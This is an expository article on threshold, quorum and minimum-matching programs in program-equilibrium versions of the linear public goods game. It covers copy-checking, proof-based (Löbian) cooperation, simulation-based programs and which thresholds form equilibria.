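# Threshold and minimum-matching programs in public goods games

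## Public goods games played by programs

Threshold programs and minimum-matching programs are rules for deciding how much to contribute to a public good. A threshold program contributes only if enough other players contribute, while a minimum-matching program gives as much as the lowest contributor among the others. Game theorists study these rules in program games, where each player submits a computer program that can read all the others before it acts. In a standard public goods game, each player does best by giving nothing, so all of them end up poorer than if everyone had given. Game theorists hope that conditional programs like these can prevent this outcome.

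### The linear public goods game

A public goods game is a game in which contributing costs the contributor and benefits every player, contributor or not. In the linear version, n players each start with one unit of money, and player i pays an amount aᵢ between 0 and 1 into a common fund. Player i's payoff is

uᵢ = 1 − aᵢ + m · (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The term 1 − aᵢ is the money the player keeps, and the rest of the payoff is the player's benefit from the fund. The marginal return m is what each player receives from each unit in the fund, whoever paid it in.

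Write S for the total that the other players contribute. The payoff then becomes

uᵢ = 1 + m·S − (1 − m)·aᵢ

Player i has no control over S. If m is below 1, the last term is a loss that grows with aᵢ, so contributing nothing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. Yet if all n players contribute nothing, each ends up with 1, while full contribution would give each n·m, which is more than 1 when m exceeds 1/n. The dilemma therefore exists when m lies between 1/n and 1.

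The running example has ten players and a marginal return of 0.4. A player who contributes a full unit gets 0.4 back, for a net loss of 0.6, and gives the other nine players a total of 3.6. If players contribute either a full unit or nothing, the payoffs depend only on how many contribute.

| Number of contributors | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | – |
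| 9 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | – | 1.0 |

When everyone contributes, each player receives 4. If one player defects, that player receives 4.6 and the other nine receive 3.6. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 0.6 no matter how many of the others contribute.

With two players, the linear game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For example, when m = 0.75, two contributors get 1.5 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player contributes, the contributor gets 0.75 and the defector gets 1.75.

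The word "threshold" can be confusing because some authors define the good itself as having a threshold. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), for instance, uses "public goods game" only for a good that needs a minimum of joint cooperation before it exists. The linear game has no such minimum, because the first unit yields as much as the tenth. Any threshold discussed below is part of the players' programs.

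### Programs that read one another

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a contribution directly. Each program receives the source code of the other programs as input and returns an action, and the actions determine the payoffs as in the original game. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs from which no single player gains by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz (2004) points out in *Program Equilibrium* that this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium (no player gains by changing strategy alone) applied to the choice of programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the same definition. The definition assumes that every program eventually returns an action, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a programming language without loops.

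His motivating example was already close to a public good. Programmers decide, through their programs, whether to open some of their private disk space to public use. Each would prefer to keep their own disk closed while the others share, and with two programmers this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Tennenholtz coined the term, but the idea is twenty years older. Preston McAfee set it out in 1984 in an unpublished article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard (1988) reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. He explains in a closing note that he learned of McAfee's article only as his own paper was about to go to print. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, recast the setting as a game between Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and credited both McAfee and Howard. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge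 (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept, but McAfee has the better claim, based on Howard's own note.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, see program games as models of smart contracts and of AI agents whose code other agents can read. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, add human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. Program games can also model binding conditional promises. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a legal contract, which each side commits to honour if the other does, and *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposes that countries bind themselves to climate measures that depend on other countries' measures.

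Letting programs read each other's code adds equilibria but does not remove the one in which nobody contributes. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows for two players that any equilibrium in definite actions remains an equilibrium when each player's action is replaced by a program that ignores its input and always takes that action. The same argument works for ten players. If nine programs contribute nothing regardless of what they read, the tenth player can do no better than contribute nothing, so ten unconditional defectors form a program equilibrium with a payoff of 1 each.

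### The copy-checking program

The simplest of the added equilibria uses a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. For two players it reads:

```
COPY-CHECK
  if the other program is identical to this program:
      contribute 1
  else:
      contribute 0
```

Suppose both players submit this program, with m = 0.75. The texts match, so both contribute and each gets 1.5. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, and the remaining copy contributes 0. The player who switched then gets 1 − 0.25·a, where a is the new program's contribution. This is at most 1, which is less than 1.5, so neither player gains by switching. Mutual contribution is therefore a program equilibrium, even though contributing is a dominated action in the underlying game.

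Howard called his version MIRROR and imagined entering it in a tournament where five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. Mutual cooperation earns each program 2 points, and mutual defection earns each 1. A copy of MIRROR gets 2 points from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13, while a program that always defects gets 9.

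A program that stored its own complete text for comparison would have to be longer than itself. Howard avoided this problem by splitting the program into instructions and a quoted copy of those instructions. The instructions check that the other program begins with the quoted text and that the remainder is that same text in quotation marks. Only an exact copy passes both checks. His BASIC implementation has 37 lines: 18 of instructions, 18 of data that repeat them, and a final END.

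The difficulty with COPY-CHECK is that it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. Howard noticed that anyone can make a second self-recognising program by inserting a few extra spaces, and that the two versions will then defect against each other. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes one player who writes "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if different, defect, else cooperate". These programs have the same logic but defect against each other. Players who can talk beforehand may agree on a text, but people who write their programs separately, at different times and for more complicated tasks, will rarely produce identical text.

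More players make this worse. Suppose each of ten programs contributes only if the other nine are exact copies of it, and one of the ten contains a stray space. Each of the nine matching programs finds one program that differs from it, and the tenth finds nine, so all ten contribute nothing. Each player gets 1 instead of 4, even though every player wrote a program intended to cooperate.

Several authors have tried to loosen the check. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the game at hand, so that programs could differ in everything else. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* defines a "kinship-recognizing" program that also cooperates with programs sufficiently similar to itself. Later work mostly considers whether the other program contributes, rather than how it is written. Oesterheld concedes in the same interview that robustness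 in this sense remains an intuitive notion, without a formal definition like that of Nash equilibrium. Robustness still seems the right goal for a group of ten independent authors.

### How much the general theorem settles

Tennenholtz extended the copy-checking idea to finite games with any number of players. His program lists the actions that everyone should take and, for each player, the punishments that the others will carry out if that player submits a different program. He proved that these program equilibria can deliver any feasible and individually rational combination of payoffs. Feasible means that some choice of strategies by the players produces it. Individually rational means that every player gets at least the lowest payoff that the others could force on that player.

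In the linear public goods game this second amount is 1, because the worst the others can do to a player is contribute nothing, and the player's best reply is then to keep the whole unit. So the theorem covers every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least 1. This includes full contribution, which gives everyone 4, but also an arrangement in which nine named players contribute and get 3.6 each while the tenth contributes nothing and gets 4.6. None of the nine gains by submitting a different program, because the others would then stop contributing and that player would get at most 1.

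The theorem shows that programs can sustain full contribution, but it gives little reason to expect that outcome over others. It also relies on comparing program text, so a stray space can again make the comparison fail. Both limitations are reasons to study specific programs that set a simple condition on what the other players contribute.

### Quorum, unanimity and minimum-matching programs

A quorum program contributes if and only if at least k players, itself included, contribute. The number k is its threshold.

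```
QUORUM(k)
  others = number of other players who contribute
  if others + 1 >= k:
      contribute 1
  else:
      contribute 0
```

The "+ 1" matters because authors differ on whether the threshold counts the program itself. Here it does, so the rule "I contribute if at least j others do" has the threshold k = j + 1. With ten players, "at least seven others" means k = 8. QUORUM(1) contributes unconditionally, since the program alone meets its own threshold.

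A unanimity program is a quorum program whose threshold equals the number of players:

```
UNANIMITY
  run QUORUM(n)
```

In the running example, a unanimity program contributes only if all nine others do. Unlike the copy-checkers above, ten unanimity programs can cooperate even if strangers wrote them in different styles, provided that each program can establish what the others will do. But as with the copy-checkers, a single player who contributes nothing stops everyone else from contributing.

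Both programs deal in whole units. Where players can contribute any amount between 0 and 1, a natural counterpart is the minimum-matching program, which contributes as much as the lowest contributor among the others, up to a cap:

```
MINIMUM-MATCHING(cap)
  lowest = smallest contribution among the other players
  contribute the smaller of lowest and cap
```

A minimum-matching program with a cap of 0.8 contributes 0.3 if eight of the others contribute 1 and the ninth contributes 0.3. If all nine contribute 1, it contributes 0.8. When the only possible contributions are 0 and 1 and the cap is 1, the program does the same thing as a unanimity program, because the lowest of the other contributions is 1 only if everyone else contributes.

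All three are what *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* calls conditional commitment functions, which are binding rules that set a player's contribution for every combination of the others' contributions. The term is useful because it covers promises between governments or companies as well as code.

These definitions leave open a problem that Rubinstein identified in the two-player case. When he compared possible justifications for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, he found nothing illogical in "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me", the copy-checker's rule. But he objected that "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" is not an algorithm and does not fix a unique action when the other player follows the same rule.

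For two players that second rule is the unanimity program, and his objection also applies to larger groups. Take ten quorum programs with k = 8. If all ten contribute, each counts ten contributors and its condition holds. If none contributes, each counts at most itself, which is fewer than eight, so contributing nothing is equally correct. No outcome in between satisfies all ten programs. Minimum-matching programs allow even more outcomes. With a cap of 1, any common contribution from 0 to 1 is consistent with all ten programs. Whether such a group ends up with 4 each or 1 each therefore depends on the procedure the programs use to work out one another's contributions.

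## How programs that wait for one another reach a decision

A programmer can keep quorum programs from waiting for one another indefinitely by having them count something other than contributions, work down from the case where everyone contributes, search for a proof about the whole group, or run the other programs. Some of these methods can leave a program contributing alone.

### Willing programs and actual contributors

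The simplest solution is to count the programs that are willing to contribute instead of those that do contribute. Szolnoki and Perc (2012) use this method in their simulations in *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*. Players meet in groups of five, and each conditional contributor gives if at least a certain number of the others are willing to give. Everyone except an unconditional defector counts as willing, however demanding their own condition. No program has to wait for another's decision, because willingness is a fixed property of each program and does not depend on the outcome.

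The drawback of counting willing programs is that a willing program may not contribute. Suppose a group of five has a marginal return of 0.4. One program needs one willing other, a second needs four, and the remaining three defect. The first program counts the second as willing and contributes. The second finds only one willing other, so it withholds. The first program therefore contributes alone and gets 0.4, while each of the others gets 1.4. If it had counted actual contributions, it would have withheld and kept 1, because the second program can never contribute in a group with three defectors.

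Szolnoki and Perc describe willingness as an "easy promise" and also try a stricter rule, under which a player who needs i others to contribute counts only those who need i or fewer. This rule still counts types of player rather than contributions, and it can make players contribute when too few others do or withhold when enough others would have contributed. In their example, the five players need 0, 3, 3, 4 and 4 others. The two who need three each find only two others who need three or fewer, so they withhold. The two who need four each find four others who need four or fewer, so they contribute, as does the player who needs none. The players who need four therefore have only two fellow contributors each, though every player's condition would have been met if all five had contributed.

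Szolnoki and Perc therefore restrict the strict rule to groups with at least one defector, but this does not fully fix it. In a group with one defector and four players who need 0, 2, 3 and 3 others to contribute, the player who needs two withholds, and both players who need three contribute even though only two others do. A quorum program avoids these errors by counting contributions, but it needs a way to work out what they will be.

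### Striking out programs from the top

If the programs can read one another's thresholds, they can all run the same short procedure. It starts with every program that might contribute and removes those whose thresholds are too high to be met.

```
ELIMINATE
  candidates = all quorum programs in the group
  repeat:
      c = number of candidates
      strike out every candidate with a threshold above c
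  until a round strikes out nobody
  the remaining candidates contribute 1, all others 0
```

Suppose a game has six players, of which five are quorum programs with thresholds 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6, and one is a defector. The procedure starts with the five programs as candidates. The program with threshold 6 needs six contributors, so it drops out. The other four have thresholds of 4 or less, so they stay and contribute. With a marginal return of 0.4, each of them gets 1.6. The defector gets 2.6, and so does the program with threshold 6, which free-rides even though its author was ready to contribute in a full group.

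The process can also start with no contributors and add programs whose thresholds are met. Each program can count only itself at first, and the lowest threshold is 2, so no program joins and all six players each get 1.

Both outcomes are consistent, meaning that every program does what its rule requires given what the others do. The elimination procedure always finds the largest consistent outcome, the one in which the most programs contribute. To see why, take any consistent outcome in which c programs contribute. None of them has a threshold above c. All of them are candidates in the first round, so there are at least c candidates and the round eliminates none of these c programs. The same holds in every later round, so the final list includes every program that contributes in any consistent outcome. The final list is also consistent, because each eliminated program had too few other candidates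 to meet its threshold even when everyone on the final list was still a candidate.

Small differences in thresholds can greatly change how many programs contribute. If the five thresholds are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the program with threshold 6 drops out because the defector leaves only five possible contributors. That leaves four candidates, which is too few for the program with threshold 5, and the rest drop out one by one until nobody contributes. Now suppose an unconditional contributor replaces the defector in the original group. Counting up from nobody, the unconditional contributor brings in the program with threshold 2, and those two bring in both programs with threshold 3. The program with threshold 4 follows, and then the one with threshold 6. All six now contribute, whether the procedure starts from nobody or from everybody.

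The elimination argument relies only on the fact that quorum programs never contribute less when others contribute more. Minimum-matching programs share this property. The Knaster–Tarski theorem implies that any group of programs with this property has a largest consistent outcome. If every program starts at its highest contribution and repeatedly responds to the others, contributions can only fall, but never below those in any consistent outcome, so they settle at the largest one.

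Without thresholds, there may be no consistent outcome. Suppose one program copies the other's action and the second does the opposite of the first. If the second contributes, the first does too, so the second should have withheld. If the second withholds, the first does too, so the second should have contributed. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) raises this problem with the programs of van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, which set conditions on one another's outputs. In many interesting cases, the paper argues, such conditions have several solutions or none. Thresholds ensure that there is at least one solution, and elimination chooses between them when there are several.

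### Contributing on a proof

Elimination requires a list of thresholds, and programs by ten different authors may not display their thresholds in a form the others recognise. Barasz and colleagues instead have programs reason about one another's behaviour. Their program FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program cooperates with it. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks possible.

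The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system proves "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it also proves S itself. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If S is a contradiction, the quoted claim means that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

A quorum program can use the same idea:

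```
PROOF-QUORUM(k)
  search for a proof that at least k players contribute
  if the search succeeds:
      contribute 1
  else:
      contribute 0
```

In the earlier group of one defector and five programs with thresholds 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6, let S be the statement that the programs with thresholds 2, 3, 3 and 4 all contribute.

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. A few more lines turn it into a proof that at least four players contribute, and so at least three and at least two.
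2. Each of the four programs then finds the proof it is looking for and contributes, which makes S true.
3. These two steps follow from the code of the four programs, so the formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S. The four programs find the proof and contribute.

The program with threshold 6 needs a proof that all six players contribute. That statement is false, and sound axioms do not prove false statements, so the program withholds. The result is the same as under elimination, and this holds for any group. The four steps work for the contributors in the group's largest consistent outcome, and no other program contributes, because a program that acts on a proof contributes only if its threshold is met.

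The argument extends a five-line proof that Barasz and colleagues give for two FairBots with different code, so it still holds when programs differ by a stray space. The programs can even use different axioms, as long as their systems share a core strong enough for the argument.

The programs reach the largest consistent outcome because they withhold by default and look for proof of success. Looking for proof of failure instead brings about the failure, even though contributing by default seems more generous. Suppose ten programs contribute unless they find a proof that fewer than eight players contribute, and let S be "nobody contributes". If there were a proof of S, every program would find that fewer than eight contribute and would withhold, so S would be true. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves S, and all ten programs withhold.

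Real programs cannot search forever, but they can check all proofs up to some length. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots limited in this way still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with such limited resources. The searches may still be impractical, and Barasz and colleagues concede that their programs are often very far from efficient. According to *Math for AI safety*, researchers have since formalised such arguments in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and built a pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs automatically. The pipeline handles pairs of programs, but a quorum needs proofs about a whole group.

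### A shorter proof for unanimity

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch later proved a theorem that covers the unanimity case for three agents. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that a proof of "everyone cooperates" would be enough to make everyone cooperate. The theorem shows that all three then cooperate. It relies on a lemma by James Payor, which *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains in words.

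A group is trustworthy, in the sense used here, if a proof that it will cooperate guarantees that it does. The agents' rules imply that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it is trustworthy. If there is a proof that the group cooperates, there is also a proof that it is trustworthy, because any group that cooperates meets the definition. The agents' rules then imply that the group cooperates. A proof of cooperation therefore guarantees cooperation, so the group is trustworthy. This argument is itself a proof that the group is trustworthy, so by the agents' rules the group cooperates.

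Critch counts about six lines of logic for this proof, compared with about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem. The lemma also works with "at least k players contribute" in place of "everyone cooperates", provided that at least k programs follow the matching rule.

According to the discussion of Critch's post, the rule does not lead an agent to cooperate with a group of defectors. One reader had worried that it might, because an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. An agent that could prove that "everyone cooperates" has no proof would therefore find its condition met and cooperate. But no agent can prove this. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so proving that some statement has no proof would also prove the system consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Another comment shows that, for two players,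 an agent using the new rule cooperates in exactly the same cases as FairBot.

The same limit is a problem for programs that depend on others withholding. Suppose the program that copies and the one that does the opposite each act only on a proof. To contribute, the second program must prove that the copier withholds, which means proving that the copier's search, which has no limit on proof length, will fail. It cannot prove this, so it withholds. The copier then finds no proof of a contribution and withholds too. Both programs reach a decision, but the second withholds even though its author wanted it to contribute when the copier withholds. The same obstacle appears in the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, where proving that a fair program defects against a defector requires the extra assumption that the axioms are consistent. Quorum programs need only proofs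 that others contribute, so they don't need this assumption.

### Running the other programs

Cooper and colleagues point out that proofs may be infeasible when the other program is, for example, a large neural network. A program can still run the network to see what it does, but if the other program runs the first in turn, the simulations never end. Oesterheld's 2019 solution for two players has each program cooperate with a small probability e without running the other, and otherwise run the other program and copy its action. Eventually one of the nested programs cooperates without running another, which ends the simulations. If e is 0.01, this takes 100 program runs on average.

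With more players, a program that simulates everyone else starts several chains of simulations at once. In a group of ten, each program launches nine simulations 99% of the time, or 8.91 on average. Each of those launches another 8.91 on average, which makes about 79 at the second level and 707 at the third. Cooper and colleagues prove that whenever each program launches more than one simulation on average, the process has a positive probability of never ending. Here it ends only about 1% of the time, nearly always because the first program contributes without simulating anyone. To bring the average down to one, e, the probability that a program does this, would have to be 8/9.

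One way to prevent the explosion is to simulate only one other player:

```
COPY-ONE(e)
  with probability e:
      contribute 1
  otherwise:
      pick one of the other players at random
      run that player's program and copy its action
```

If all ten players submit this program, every chain ends in a contribution and all ten contribute. Now replace one program with a defector, and let p be the probability that each of the remaining nine contributes. A COPY-ONE program contributes without looking with probability e. Otherwise it picks the defector one time in nine and another COPY-ONE program eight times in nine, so

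p = e + (1 − e) · (8/9) · p

With e = 0.01, the solution is p = 1/12, or about 8%. At each step, a chain has a 1% chance of ending in a contribution and an 11% chance of reaching the defector, so eleven out of twelve chains end with the defector. A second defector lowers p to about 4%.

The program therefore behaves almost like a unanimity program, because one defector stops most contributions. A single simulation does not show whether a group has nine contributors or five, so the program's author cannot set a threshold of eight. Raising e to 0.1 increases the contribution rate with one defector to 50%, but only because the programs contribute more often without checking anyone.

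The program deters defection. In the running example, a player who switches from COPY-ONE with e = 0.01 to defection gets 1.3 on average instead of 4. Cooper and colleagues show that this kind of program is an equilibrium in a three-player prisoner's dilemma if e is at most 1/3. For ten players and a marginal return of 0.4, the same calculation gives a limit of 5/14, or about 0.36. The program works because withholding hurts everyone equally. Copying a random player fails in another three-player game that Cooper and colleagues describe, where punishments are aimed at one player.

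### Simulations that stop together

To count contributors, a program has to simulate everyone and still finish. Cooper and colleagues achieve this by giving all programs the same list of random numbers. A quorum version looks like this:

```
SIMULATED-QUORUM(k, list)
  if the first number in the list is below e:
      contribute 1
  else:
      run all other programs on the list without its first number
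      contribute 1 if at least k − 1 of them contribute, else 0
```

Every simulation at a given depth reads the same number, so all of them stop at the same level. At that level, every quorum program contributes without checking what the others do. One level up, each program counts these contributions and withholds if there are too few, and each level above does the same with the contributions from the level below it. The simulations carry out the elimination procedure, one round per level. With thresholds 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6 and one defector, four programs contribute 99% of the time. In the other 1%, the first number is below e, and all five contribute without checking. If the programs withheld at the deepest level instead, every level above would count no contributions and withhold too, so none would contribute.

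Some groups need more rounds, but ten players never need more than ten. With e = 0.01, the simulations go at least ten levels deep about 90% of the time. The number of simulations multiplies at each level, but most are duplicates. Cooper and colleagues show that each level has only as many different simulations as there are players, so a program that stores its results finishes in a reasonable time. This weakens a claim in *Acausal normalcy* that arguments and proofs are much more efficient than simulations because nested arguments avoid endless recursion. Simulations can avoid it too if they share a source of randomness.

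Sharing a sequence of numbers requires some agreement in advance. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld calls this a drawback of the method, but says that small differences do not stop the programs from finishing. For example, if players choose slightly different values of e, the simulations end at the first number in the sequence that is below all of those values.

If each program has only its own private random numbers, the simulations still end, but the simulated actions may differ from what the other programs actually do. A player can exploit this by defecting at random, since the other programs may fail to detect the defection or may detect it at different times. Cooper and colleagues show that this can rule out full cooperation in some games. The linear public goods game avoids this problem because each contribution adds the same amount to everyone's payoff whatever the others do.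 They prove that in games of this type, programs with private randomness can sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem covers, except those that leave some player with only the guaranteed minimum, so full contribution is still possible.

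## Which thresholds form an equilibrium

Quorum programs can reach full contribution, but whether they form an equilibrium depends on their thresholds. The calculations below assume that each player contributes everything or nothing, and that the programs settle on the largest consistent outcome, as they do under elimination or proof search.

### One threshold for everyone

Suppose all ten players in the running example submit QUORUM(8). All ten contribute, and each gets 4. If one player switches to a program that always defects, each of the other nine programs counts nine contributors, one more than its threshold, and still contributes. The defector gets 1 + 0.4 · 9 = 4.6, so ten copies of QUORUM(8) are not an equilibrium.

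The same happens at every threshold from 1 to 9. In a group of n players, a lone defector leaves n − 1 contributors, which is enough to meet any threshold below n. The defector's payoff rises from n·m to 1 + (n − 1)·m, a gain of 1 − m. Defecting in the game without programs yields the same gain, so a shared threshold below n does not deter a lone defector.

Of the thresholds from 1 to 10, only ten, which requires unanimity, is an equilibrium when everyone shares it. If one player defects, only nine possible contributors remain, so they all withhold and the defector gets 1 instead of 4. No other program would earn the player more than 4, because any program must either withhold, which earns 1, or contribute, which earns at most 4. Unanimity is an equilibrium whenever n·m is at least 1, which is always true in the dilemma.

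Unanimity also remains stable when several players change their programs together. In *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022) analyse an agreement under which everyone contributes in full if everyone signs, but those who signed contribute nothing if anyone refuses. They prove that signing is a strong equilibrium, meaning that no coalition can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. Suppose s of the ten players break away. The rest stop contributing, so the coalition benefits only from its own contributions. Its members average 1 each if they contribute nothing, 0.4·s if they all contribute in full, and an amount between those two figures otherwise. None of these averages exceeds the 4 that each player earns when everyone signs, so at least one member fails to gain. Gürdal and colleagues also credit Heitzig with a related result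 about coalitions for conditional commitment functions.

### Smaller groups of contributors

A threshold below ten can form an equilibrium if some players stay out. Suppose eight players submit QUORUM(8) and the other two always defect. The eight contributors get 3.2 each and the two outsiders get 4.2. If a contributor withdraws, the other seven fall short of the threshold and also defect, so the payoff of the player who withdrew falls from 3.2 to 1. If an outsider joins, that player's payoff falls from 4.2 to 3.6.

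Ten copies of QUORUM(8) do not form an equilibrium, because any one player can stop contributing and the other nine will still meet the threshold of eight and contribute. With exactly eight contributors, each one is pivotal, since the threshold is missed if any of them leaves.

When k players contribute and the threshold is k, each contributor gets m·k and would get 1 by withdrawing. Each outsider gets 1 + m·k and would get m·(k + 1) by joining, which is lower by 1 − m. This is therefore an equilibrium exactly when m·k is at least 1. With m = 0.4, that requires at least three contributors.

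| Contributors (k) | Possible groups | Each contributor gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 210 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 252 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 210 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 120 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 45 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.0 | – |

Ten players who each contribute or withhold can produce 1,024 outcomes, of which 969 are equilibria. The groups account for 968 of these, and the other is the outcome in which nobody contributes. The remaining 55 outcomes are not equilibria because they have only one or two contributors, who would be better off keeping their money.

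Reischmann (2015), in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, proves a general version of this result. In his mechanism, players send their thresholds to a central device that selects the largest consistent outcome, which programs would otherwise find by elimination. He shows that an outcome can be a Nash equilibrium if and only if no player would prefer that nobody contributed. His theorem also covers players who value the good differently.

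The contributors do not all need the same threshold. In one of Reischmann's examples, five players with a marginal return of 0.4 choose thresholds 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. All five contribute and get 2 each, and none of them gains by withdrawing. If a player with threshold 5 withdraws, the other two with that threshold also stop, and the player who withdrew gets 1.8 because only the two players with threshold 1 still contribute. If a player with threshold 1 withdraws, all three players with threshold 5 stop, and the player who withdrew gets 1.4 because only one contributor remains.

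### Who should be in the group

Every player prefers any of the 968 contributing groups to no contributions, since even the members of a group of three get 1.2 instead of 1. But an outsider always gets 1 more than a contributor, so although the players all want a group to form, they disagree about who should be in it.

The disagreement can result in no one contributing. Suppose eight players have submitted QUORUM(9), and the last two must each choose between QUORUM(9) and defecting. If both choose QUORUM(9), all ten players contribute and get 4 each. If one of the two defects, that player gets 4.6 and the others get 3.6 each. If both defect, only eight possible contributors remain, so no one contributes and everyone gets 1. The last two players are in a game of chicken, in which each prefers to defect if the other chooses QUORUM(9), and to choose QUORUM(9) if the other defects.

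Players may also disagree about the size of the group. An outsider to a group of eight or nine earns more than under full contribution, but an outsider to a group of seven earns 3.8, which is less. If all three outsiders joined that group of seven, every player would gain, but one who joined alone would lose 0.6. The same holds for all smaller groups, so 912 of the 968 outcomes leave everyone worse off than full contribution. The other 56, with eight, nine or ten contributors, are Pareto efficient, meaning no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off.

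This waste does not occur in Reischmann's five-player examples. With m = 0.4, groups of three, four and five are all Pareto efficient because at most two players stay outside. If both joined, each would pay 1 and gain only 0.8 from the two extra contributions. In games with more players, there can be enough outsiders that they would all gain by joining together.

Dufwenberg and Patel (2015), in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, look for a solution in the players' relationships. In their opening example, a boss needs exactly two members of staff as union representatives, and everyone would rather someone else volunteered. They model players who like to return kindness, and let volunteers share the work if too many come forward. Suppose a group of three needs two volunteers, and two of the players are friends who care strongly about repaying each other. If one friend volunteers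 with the third player, the other friend wants to join to lighten the load. If all three volunteer, the third player drops out. The only strict equilibrium, in which anyone who deviated would be worse off, is for the two friends to volunteer. Neither reciprocity nor shared work selects a group by itself, and they find that some networks of relationships still leave several equilibria or none. The model also assumes that everyone knows how much each player cares about each of the others, which is plausible for a small team but not for programs written by strangers.

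### When players cannot agree on a threshold

All-defect remains an equilibrium because nobody can start a group alone. When everyone else defects, a player who switches to a unanimity program loses nothing, since the program will not contribute by itself. If all ten switched, they would get 4 each, but the first nine to switch gain nothing until the tenth does. A player who submits a unanimity program also gives up the chance to free-ride, which would have paid 4.6 if the other nine had all chosen a threshold of 9.

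A threshold that is one too high can stop everyone from contributing. Suppose eight players intend to form a group of eight while two defect, but one of the eight writes QUORUM(9) by mistake. Only eight players could contribute, so that program withholds. The other seven then fall short of their threshold and withhold too. The eight each get 1 instead of 3.2, and the two defectors each get 1 instead of 4.2. If one defector had submitted QUORUM(8) instead, nine players could have contributed, and all nine would have done so.

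Thresholds that are slightly too low do less damage. If up to six of the eight players write QUORUM(7) instead of QUORUM(8), all eight still contribute and each is still pivotal. If seven do, the remaining player can defect while the other seven keep contributing, which raises the defector's payoff from 3.2 to 3.8 and lowers the others' to 2.8.

A program with a very low threshold instead risks contributing at a loss. A QUORUM(2) program with one fellow contributor gets 0.8, less than it would have kept by withholding. Reischmann points out that when m is 0.4, thresholds 1 and 2 never do better than threshold 3 and sometimes do worse. Players can therefore discard both, which leaves thresholds 3 to 10.

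Reischmann's answer is to let players revise their thresholds repeatedly. He assumes they make a change only if it does not hurt them immediately and others cannot exploit it later. A threshold is exploitable if the others could change theirs so that the player still contributes but ends up worse off than before. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, describe the unexploitable choices as risk-free.

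In the running example, this process can turn a group of seven contributors into a group of ten. Two of the three outsiders can switch to threshold 10, one after the other, without any immediate effect. When the third switches, all ten contribute, and the three get 4 each instead of 3.8. A group of eight stays as it is, because its two outsiders would fall from 4.2 to 4. Reischmann proves that the stable outcomes are exactly the Pareto-efficient ones in which everyone who values the good is better off than if nobody contributed. In the running example, these are the 56 outcomes with at least eight contributors.

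The proof depends on repeated play, and Reischmann acknowledges that the mechanism may suit only repeated problems. For a single decision, he suggests playing five trial rounds and carrying out the one with the highest contributions, or letting players talk first. He argues that players have no reason to lie about their intended thresholds, since failed coordination hurts everyone. This argument is convincing when players already agree on who will contribute. Otherwise, a player can gain by saying they intend to defect, because if the other nine believe it and choose threshold 9, that player gets 4.6.

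### Goods that have a threshold of their own

In the linear game, contributors are pivotal only because of the programs, but they can be pivotal without a program if the good exists only when enough people contribute. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analyse a game in which each player either makes a fixed contribution or does not. In Dufwenberg and Patel's description of the payoffs, the good is worth 1 to each player and requires at least w contributors, each of whom pays a cost x between 0 and 1.

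When the threshold w is more than 1 but less than the number of players, the pure-strategy equilibria have either no contributors or exactly w. With exactly w, a contributor gets 1 − x and would get 0 by withdrawing, because the good would no longer be provided. A non-contributor already gets 1 and would get only 1 − x by contributing. With no contributors, a player who contributed alone would lose x and the good would still not be provided.

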